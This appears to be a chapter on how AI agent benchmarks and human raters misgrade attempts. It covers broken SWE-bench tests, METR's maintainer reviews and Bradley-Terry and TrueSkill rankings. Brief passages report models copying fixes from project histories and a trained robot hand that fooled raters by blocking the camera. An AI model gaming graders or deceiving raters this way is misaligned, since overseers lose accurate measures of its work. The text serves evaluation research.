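In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required unstated details, like the function name above, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

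OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so these rates do not describe the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct work are probably more common among those problems. The 59.4% represents 82 problems, so the overall rate would be about 16% if the other 362 of the benchmark's 500 problems had no such flaws. Choosing problems the model kept failing is also a poor way to find false passes. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found tests accepting wrong patches in 26 of the 500 problems.

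If no agent could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions from memory. On such tasks, a model may pass because it saw the fix during training.

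OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

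This audit comes closer to a rate for the whole benchmark, but the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it misses any flaws in the other 445. False passes may be the easiest to miss. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

Agents can pass some broken tasks. If they had failed every broken task in SWE-Bench Pro, the best score would have been about 70%, but it had already reached 80.3%. An agent might submit an incomplete fix that weak tests accept, correctly guess an unstated requirement, or copy the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

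### Rechecking rollouts marked as failures

Dong and colleagues audited individual verdicts instead of tasks. Their July 2026 review covered 150 public rollouts that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet judged every rollout from its actions, written reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the rollouts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

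| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task completed | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Automatic checks misgraded 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had completed the task in 16 of these cases, and the task was impossible in the other seven. For example, one OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

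The measured rate of wrong verdicts depends on who judges. On the 104 rollouts that all four raters reviewed, their estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. GPT-5.5 found 14 completed tasks with screenshots and eight without them. The samples are also too small to compare benchmarks. Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena failures, for example, is consistent with a true error rate as high as 14%. The audit does not estimate false passes, because it included no rollouts that the benchmarks had scored as successes.

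Other reviews have found lower rates. Experts in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found that graders had wrongly failed nine of 168 rollouts on physics research tasks. *ProbeAgent* attributes 3.1% of 940 recorded failures to the testing software.

The share of recorded failures that are wrong tends to rise as agents improve, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a grader never passes a failed task but rejects 5% of completed ones. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, about 2% of its recorded failures are wrong. If it succeeds 90% of the time, about 31% are wrong, because there are fewer real failures and more successes to reject. This is one reason to expect many flawed tasks among those that strong models still fail.

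### When the grader does not run

A sound grading rule doesn't help if the software never applies it. In the τ-bench case from Liu described earlier, the grader runs only after the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Rollouts where neither happened were stored as failures without being graded, which put a general-purpose agent 13 points behind a specialised one.

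The error affected some models much more than others. Grading every rollout raised the general-purpose agent's score by 7 points when it ran on GPT-4.1, from 0.20 to 0.27, but by 20 points when it ran on o4-mini, from 0.18 to 0.38. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem and added a notice in October 2026 that marks these scores as a lower bound, but as of November 3 they had not changed the scores.

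Other faults are just as easy to miss:

- To work out the correct final state, τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the same environment, which logs those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools at all, but the log contained the complete correct solution.
- *Sandman* (2026), on a service for training agents, reports a default time limit of 300 seconds that failed correct reference solutions. They passed with a limit of 1,800 seconds.
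- *NFTBench* counts 11 rollouts without a grade report as failures, and eight of them belong to one model, Claude Opus 5.5.
- In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the researchers at first counted 30 rollouts cut off by connection errors as failures. They now rerun such cases.

Liu recommends publishing the share of rollouts that the grader scored. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a stricter rule. If rollouts remain ungraded after a rerun, it requires two scores, one counting them all as failures and the other counting them all as successes. With 49% of rollouts ungraded, the general-purpose agent's score of 0.30 would have become a range from 0.30 to about 0.79, too wide to support any claim about a 13-point gap.

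### Repairs and their side effects

When a task's instructions and test don't match, developers can change either one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two repairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The company Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the tests check. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which revised 28 tasks, more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Both approaches prevent false fails, but adding the expected details to the instructions gives the agent part of the answer. Z.ai also fixed faults in the computing environment, and these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

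Later versions still have tests that accept faulty output. Zhang and colleagues found such tests in six of the 33 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks they could test. The graders that their own system writes with a language model had the opposite problem on the same benchmark, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions.

Dropping faulty tasks can also raise scores sharply. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including contradictions with the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions and faults in the database or grading. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average score for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it would tend to miss faulty tasks that are too easy to pass.

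Repairing a grader also makes old and new scores hard to compare. After τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 airline tasks, Liu regraded 800 older rollouts. The verdict changed on 77 rollouts, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Regrading can also fail without reporting an error. The software misread the format of four files of telecom rollouts and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points.

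### Which errors change the ranking

Tasks that no agent can pass shrink the gaps between agents' scores but don't change their order. If a share b of the tasks is impossible, an agent with success rate s on the sound tasks scores (1 − b)s. With b = 0.3, two agents that succeed on 80% and 60% of the sound tasks score 56% and 42%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 14. If every agent passed that 30% of tasks instead, the two would score 86% and 72%, which is also a 14-point gap.

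Strong agents lose the most points to impossible tasks. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, strong models scored substantially higher on the tasks its developers had repaired. The change of language probably does not explain the gain, because scores on the unmodified tasks tended to be lower in Japanese.

Grading errors change how agents rank against each other when the errors depend on how an agent behaves. A grader that requires an exact format favours agents that happen to use it, and a short time limit penalises slow but correct code. Tests that require an unstated function name favour models that remember the original fix. On τ-bench, tasks where the database should stay unchanged favour an agent that rarely acts, regardless of why it doesn't act.

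Small grading errors can put agents in the wrong order when their scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that added tests to SWE-bench and found that the original tests overstated performance by only about 2%. Yet 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong.

Knowing how often a grader is wrong may not be enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a database-query benchmark (unrelated to the robot benchmark of the same name) in which about 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. They assume that the same share of recorded passes and of recorded failures is wrong, which lowers the leading agent's score from 74.9% to 69.1%. If the grader instead misjudges that share of real successes and of real failures, the true rate is 82.5%, by the formula given earlier for the observed pass rate. Finding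 out which estimate is closer requires checking samples of both the agent's passes and its failures.

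## People judging single attempts

A person usually checks such samples by watching or reading a recorded rollout and deciding whether the agent did the task. People can also judge tasks that nobody can write a reliable program to check, such as answering the question "what are you looking at right now?" But human rating is slow, raters make mistakes, and two careful raters can disagree about the same rollout.

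A careful rating study has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as success before anyone sees a rollout.
2. Choose the starting conditions and give every agent the same ones.
3. Record the rollouts.
4. Hide which agent produced each rollout, and mix the agents' rollouts together.
5. Ask raters for a verdict on each rollout by itself, and send some rollouts to more than one rater.
6. Investigate the disagreements and decide how to count them.

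### Criteria and starting conditions

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot then hesitated with the cup above the table, put it down and tipped it over. Two thought the robot had failed and the third thought it had succeeded. All three had seen the cup fall but disagreed about whether that was part of the task.

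Their suggested criterion settles this by requiring the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the rating, because a second person is more likely to notice what the wording leaves out.

Starting conditions can matter more than the choice of agent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two agents that fold shirts, with five attempts from each of five starting arrangements. The agents succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one agent had happened to get more of the easy arrangements, it would have looked much better than the other.

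Matched starting conditions also help reveal other changes. After the researchers reorganised their lab, they tested the first agent again from four of the same arrangements. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from those arrangements, but this time it failed all eight. The shirts started in the same places, so something else in the room had probably changed.

For this reason, the researchers advise testing all the agents in one session and switching between them, without telling the evaluator which one is running. They also advise against letting the people who recorded the robot's training demonstrations evaluate it, because those people know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds and may do so unintentionally.

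### DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which shows how recorded rollouts can replace live testing. The agents tested are long out of date, but the team described the procedure and the raters' mistakes in detail.

The agents act in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and movable objects. One participant, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, responds. In live tests, a person played the setter for five minutes with an agent as the solver and judged how well the agent did. The team used about 2,200 of these episodes per agent, or roughly 180 hours of play. The scores were hard to compare because people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

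The test suite replaces the live setter with a recording. The team searched a month of sessions between pairs of people, which it had not used for training, and chose ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions. Each category included easy and hard scenarios.

In each scenario, the software replays the recorded session up to a takeover point, such as just after the setter asks for a ball from the shelf. During the replay, the agent sees what the human solver saw but has no control. It then acts by itself for a fixed time. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, which produces 1,600 recordings.

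Raters watch the recordings, skipping through them as they like, and mark the moment the agent succeeds or fails, whichever comes first. An agent's score is the share of its recordings that they mark as successes.

The suite took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the live scores, compared with 0.64 for programmed tests of particular skills and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agents predicted human actions.

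The reported p-values suggest that these comparisons used about 19 agents. With so few, the rough 95% intervals for the correlations are 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite and 0.25 to 0.85 for the programmed tests, so the suite's advantage is less certain than the two correlations alone suggest. The team also notes that designers can pick scenarios that raise the correlation. Anyone who does this should check the result on agents that were not used to choose the scenarios.

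A later experiment gives another reason to prefer human verdicts to the programmed tests. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same team trained agents on the rewards from six programmed tests. These agents did well on the tests but poorly when people judged them on 162 new scenarios. The scenarios came from sessions in which people had tried to give an agent difficult instructions.

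The suite cannot test everything that live interaction can. The setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the agent cannot get an answer to a question or hand the setter an object. The software also has to restore the exact state of the recorded scene, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

Raters can also pass a lucky guess. An agent with no vision did reasonably well on the questions, partly because many had only a few plausible answers. Someone watching a single correct answer could not have known that the agent was guessing. This became obvious only when the team split the scores by category and saw that the agent had failed nearly all the instructions to act.

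### How often the raters agreed

The DeepMind team monitored its raters by mixing in reference episodes whose correct verdicts it already knew. The raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on real successes and on real failures. If they were 90% accurate on both, their TPR was 0.9 and their FPR was 0.1. By the earlier formula, a true difference of 10 points between two agents would then show up as 8 points.

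An earlier DeepMind study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), measured how often raters agreed when there was no known correct answer. Several people rated the same episodes, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct and ties as failures. Individual verdicts matched the majority 87.56% of the time for human solvers and 91.88% of the time for human setters, whom raters judged on whether their instruction fitted the prompt and the room.

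These figures overstate how reliable the raters were, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If three people rate every episode and match the majority 88% of the time, any two of them agree only about 75% of the time.

The human episodes are also an easy test of agreement between raters. Raters judged people successful more than 90% of the time, so someone who marked every episode a success without watching would probably have matched the majority about as often as the real raters did. The agents' episodes are a better test, because even the best agent succeeded only 57% of the time. Raters agreed about as often on those episodes, which they could not have done by marking every one a success.

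The same study tested whether a recorded setter can replace a live one. The best agent succeeded in 57.0% of episodes with a recording and 59.0% with a live person, and the agents ranked in the same order both ways. This supports using recorded setters, but because raters judged both sets of episodes from video, it does not show whether video judgments are correct.

### Hiding who made the attempt

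Raters who know which agent they are watching may judge it by its reputation. The clearest hints of this come from software projects, where contributors submit changes as pull requests. Maintainers, who are responsible for the code, can merge a pull request into the project, ask for changes or close it.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents and people in five projects. Maintainers and other contributors merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the human ones. People often merged their own requests without anyone else's approval, so part of this gap doesn't reflect opinions of the code. But reviewers also approved a smaller share of the agents' requests (35%) than of the human ones (53%).

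The agents' code may have been worse, but one case from the crewAI project is harder to explain that way. Agents' requests to delete a piece of code stalled awaiting approval, but the same deletion went through with a human author.

Disclosing the use of an agent may also count against a pull request. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that 76.3% of agent requests that disclosed the agent's involvement were merged, compared with 87.4% of agent requests that did not and 78.9% of human requests. This is weak evidence of bias, since the disclosed and undisclosed requests may have involved different kinds of changes. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they flagged or closed a request as low-quality AI work. The reasons they did give ranged from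 build failures to "looks AI to me".

None of these studies shows how large the bias is. An experiment could measure it by showing reviewers the same code under different names. But removing the names is simpler for an evaluator.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Rating household tasks takes little training, but judging whether a patch is good enough for a large software project requires knowing the project. The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared this kind of judgment with automatic tests.

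A METR study gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, all needed better tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do the main thing the task asked for.

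The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four patches that had passed. The original developers averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the agent may still have saved time. Four patches are too few to estimate how often passing patches are ready to merge. Even if half of passing patches were ready, a sample of four would contain none that were ready one time in 16. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

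METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) corrected these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents built on GPT-5 and four Claude models, covering 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before.

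METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not where any particular patch came from. Each patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time. The maintainers either accepted it, or asked for changes and gave a main reason. They also rated its progress towards something they could merge, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed patches to the same issue in separate rounds, so an early patch could have influenced their opinion of a later one. METR checked for this and found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient as the rounds went on.

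METR counted every patch that failed the automatic tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches, and they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. But the sample was not random, and OpenAI's first audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct work. If tests often fail correct patches, the maintainers would have accepted more patches than METR counted.

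### Using human patches as a baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. A perfect agent might also score only 68%, so METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets a normalised score of 50%. The test scores stay the same, because every human patch passes the tests.

METR reports an average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' verdicts of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together with the 68% baseline, the two gaps imply these approximate averages:

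| | Passed by the tests | Accepted by the maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalising | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After normalising | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

On these averages, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says the maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, but the share is about 42% based on the averages in the table.

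The adjustment is a special case of the formula for grader errors. It treats the maintainers as graders who accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, so the TPR is 0.68 and the FPR is 0. It also assumes that they reject good patches equally often regardless of who wrote them. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the agents' normalised scores are too high. If they recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the baseline is too high and the agents' normalised scores are too low.

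The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers' verdicts would still be well below the test scores at either end of the range.

The rejected human patches were mostly close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and 85% of the patches scored at least 80%. METR takes this as a sign that personal judgment matters most when a patch is nearly acceptable. Even when METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' normalised scores were about half their test scores.

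### How far the METR result reaches

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had wrongly passed these patches. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those count as failures if the task was to produce code that the project would keep, but not if it was only to fix the bug.

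METR acknowledges that the agents had one attempt and could not revise it, whereas human developers normally get comments and try again. The maintainers' negative verdict was a request for changes, and many of the patches might have passed after another round. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better instructions would have solved many of the problems.

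The reviews also differed from normal ones in that the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they usually rely on. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, and asked them to ignore any tests missing from the patches. That instruction favoured the agents, since 14 of the 15 patches METR reviewed in 2025 had inadequate tests.

The study did not assign a second reviewer to any patch in the main comparison, so it does not measure how often maintainers agree. This matters when comparing projects. The normalised gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person made all the decisions for pytest, so the results cannot show whether the agents did worse on that project or its reviewer was stricter.

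The evidence about the trend is much weaker than the evidence about the gap. The agents' normalised scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work than when tests did, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, scores rose faster under the maintainers than under the tests.

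The gap has a large effect on another common measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates a horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These figures are uncertain because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length.

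Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better. To repeat the study for each new release, the maintainers would have to review hundreds more patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by having maintainers write down their standards for each task in advance.

### What acceptance leaves out

Merge decisions in real projects are much easier to collect than experimental reviews, but harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 717 pull requests from agents and finds that 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. Counting these as successes gives the agent credit for some of the reviewer's work. Closed requests can be just as misleading, because maintainers sometimes close them for reasons unrelated to the code.

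Maintainers also miss defects. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' requests. Reviewers had accepted all of these requests, so acceptance rates alone would not have shown this difference.

The standard for accepting code may be changing. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that code reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive. This also happened in projects where agents were not active, so working with agents is probably not the cause. A merge rate from 2026 may therefore not be comparable with one from a few years earlier. METR's baseline avoids this problem because the same maintainers judged the human and AI patches during the same study.

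### When every rater sees the same illusion

Some errors remain no matter how carefully people watch. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on work by Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how people trained the simulated robot hand mentioned earlier. They watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. A program learned to predict their choices, and the hand trained to do what the program predicted they would like. The hand learned to fool them by blocking their view of the object it was supposed to grasp.

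More raters would not have helped, because they would all have watched from the same angle and probably agreed that the robot was holding the object. Agreement is evidence that raters are applying the same standard to what they see, but they can all be wrong if the recording hides something important. The BIRD researchers had a similar problem with contact force, which is hard to judge on video.

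The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera or a contact sensor could do the same. The general remedy is to work out what a rater needs to see to notice a failure, and make sure the recording includes it.

The risk is greater when raters' verdicts also train the agent. An agent that has never learned from its raters may block the camera by accident and cause some wrong verdicts, but one that is rewarded whenever the raters are fooled will learn to block it reliably. Evaluators can guard against this by testing the trained agent with views or measurements that were not used in its training.

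### Mistakes and differences in standards

The robot hand fooled its raters, while the people who watched the ice being poured saw everything and disagreed about the task. Both problems produce conflicting or unreliable verdicts, but they need different remedies. The 2020 DeepMind study did not try to separate them. For the Standardised Test Suite, the team reviewed 100 episodes in which a human player had attempted a scenario and a rater had marked a failure:

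| Main reason for the recorded failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or not paying attention | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| The rater applied the criteria very strictly | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |

Raters caused 41 of these failures, but only 11 of those were plain mistakes. Strict raters failed people for typing an unnecessary message, or for building a row in which a potted plant lay on its side. Ambiguous cases often depended on whether an object was pink or off-white.

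The choice of standard changes the score. The average human success rate on the suite was about 73%. Correcting only the plain mistakes would raise it to about 76%, and also accepting the strict and ambiguous cases would raise it to about 84%. The true rate could be lower than these figures, because the team did not review a matching sample of recorded successes for false passes.

A majority vote corrects most occasional mistakes by individual raters. If three raters each get 10% of the verdicts wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a vote can't correct errors that all the raters share. When the raters have different standards, the result depends on which standard is more common in that group, so another group might produce a different score from the same recordings.

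Evaluators can usually find out why raters disagreed by going back to them. If a rater changes their verdict after seeing a detail they missed, the first verdict was a mistake. If raters still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence, evaluators need to add a sentence to the criteria, which in the ice task would say whether the cup has to stay upright. If both readings are reasonable, evaluators can publish two success rates, one for getting the ice into the sink and one for doing so without knocking over the cup.

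## People comparing two attempts and ranking agents

Evaluators can avoid some disputes about standards by showing raters two attempts at the same task and asking which is better. Suppose two attempts deserve 60 and 40 points. A strict rater who passes anything above 70 fails both, and a lenient rater who passes anything above 30 passes both. They disagree about whether each attempt passes, but both prefer the 60-point attempt. Comparison also helps when nobody can say where the pass mark should be. It is hard to decide whether a waterfall in a video game is beautiful enough, but often easy to say which of two is more beautiful.

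Comparing two attempts can also be harder than judging whether each one succeeded. Both may clearly succeed and look so alike that the choice is arbitrary. If one robot is fast but spills some water and another is slow but careful, raters with different priorities will disagree about which is better, however closely they watch.

There is little evidence that people agree more on comparisons than on single verdicts. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two people independently compared 200 pairs of robot attempts and agreed on 88%. If they had only two options and chose each about half the time, that is a kappa of 0.76. Li's two experts reached a kappa of 0.78 on pass or fail verdicts for web agents. A fair test would have the same people judge the same recordings both ways.

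### From choices to ratings

The usual way to turn many choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent i a rating θi and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

If i and j have equal ratings, each has a 50% probability of winning. Rearranging the formula shows that the difference θi − θj is the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins.

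Suppose that, excluding draws, raters prefer agent A to agent B in 75% of comparisons and B to agent C in two thirds. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the rating differences are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69. They add up to 1.79, which is ln 6. The model therefore predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a win for A in about 86% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two.

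With more agents and real data, the differences rarely add up exactly, so a program looks for the ratings that make the observed choices most probable. Adding 100 to every rating would not change the predictions. Many leaderboards multiply the ratings by about 174 and add a constant such as 1,500 so they look like chess Elo ratings. On that scale, A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 120.

### Uncertainty and draws

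A rating by itself does not show how much evidence is behind it. The Bradley–Terry ratings are the same whether A wins 15 of 20 decisive comparisons with B or 150 of 200. But the 95% interval for A's true win rate runs from about 53% to 89% in the first case and from about 69% to 80% in the second.

The basic model also ignores draws. An agent with 6 wins, 2 losses and 92 draws has won 75% of its decisive comparisons, and so has an agent with 75 wins and 25 losses. But the 92 draws suggest that the first agent and its opponent are almost equally good.

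TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games, deals with both problems. For each agent, it stores a mean μ, the best estimate of the agent's skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty about that skill. The agent's performance p in any one comparison varies randomly around its skill. Agent i beats agent j if p_i − p_j is larger than a margin ε, and they draw if their performances are within ε of each other.

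After each comparison, the program raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's. The change is larger when the result was surprising or the agent's σ was large. A draw moves the two means closer. Each result also normally reduces σ, so a new agent's rating moves quickly at first and then settles.

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties, and they can calculate margins of error for its ratings. The choice of model probably matters less than whether evaluators count ties and publish the margins of error.

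### The MineRL BASALT competitions

The main historical case is the MineRL BASALT competition, held in 2021 and 2022. Teams built agents for Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks. The organisers supplied recordings of people playing but deliberately did not provide a reward function. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen with animals inside, and build a house that suited the village around it. In the 2022 waterfall task, the agent started in the mountains with a bucket of water. It had to build "a beautiful waterfall", move to a spot with a good view and press the Escape key, which counted as taking the picture.

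*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first year's judging. Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point and decided which had done it better. The organisers calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each task. To combine them, they subtracted the task's average rating from each agent's rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of the agents' ratings or by 1, whichever was larger. This minimum of 1 kept tiny differences from counting heavily on tasks where all the agents did about equally well, such as house building, where none of them made much progress.

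The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth averaged 0.05. The organisers had collected thousands of comparisons, but they thought judging again could plausibly change the order of the top three. The winner, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and averaged about −0.05 on the other three. The runner-up, obsidian, beat it on all three, so a ranking by number of tasks won would have put obsidian ahead. A public leaderboard during the competition was based on too few comparisons, and its order was completely different from the final one.

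In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and had to complete a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge. Judges had to choose the better video, justify their choice in writing and answer detailed questions about the videos. The organisers read the justifications and rejected 417 answers, for example because the text was irrelevant or duplicated.

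That left 3,049 valid comparisons by 65 workers. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, together at least a third of the total. The busiest worker gave about 10%.

The organisers also recorded two expert human players and an agent that chose its actions at random, and judges compared these recordings with those of the teams' agents. The table gives normalised TrueSkill scores for some entrants.

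| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

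The retrospective's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09. GoUp's task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91, so 2.09 is probably a misprint of the sum.

### Why draws became rarer

Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021. In 2022, the share was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% each for pens and houses. The share may have fallen because the agents had become easier to tell apart. All the 2022 agents could get around the Minecraft world, because teams started from a model that could already do so.

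But Milani and colleagues point out that the judges had changed as well. The 2021 contractors may have been more willing to call a draw than the Mechanical Turk workers. A worker who has to justify every answer, and knows the organisers can reject it, might pick a winner to look attentive. The 2022 comparisons also included human players and a random agent, which are easy to distinguish from everything else and don't appear on the 2021 leaderboard. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed to show both groups of judges the same videos.

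Fewer draws would not prove that the judging had improved, either. Someone who picks a winner by tossing a coin never reports a draw.

### Winning without following the organisers' intent

The organisers wanted to encourage research on agents that learn from human feedback, but GoUp won with trained models and handwritten scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building walls, pillars and doors. Judges who watched the videos were right to prefer its houses, but nobody had asked them whether the method would be useful outside these four tasks.

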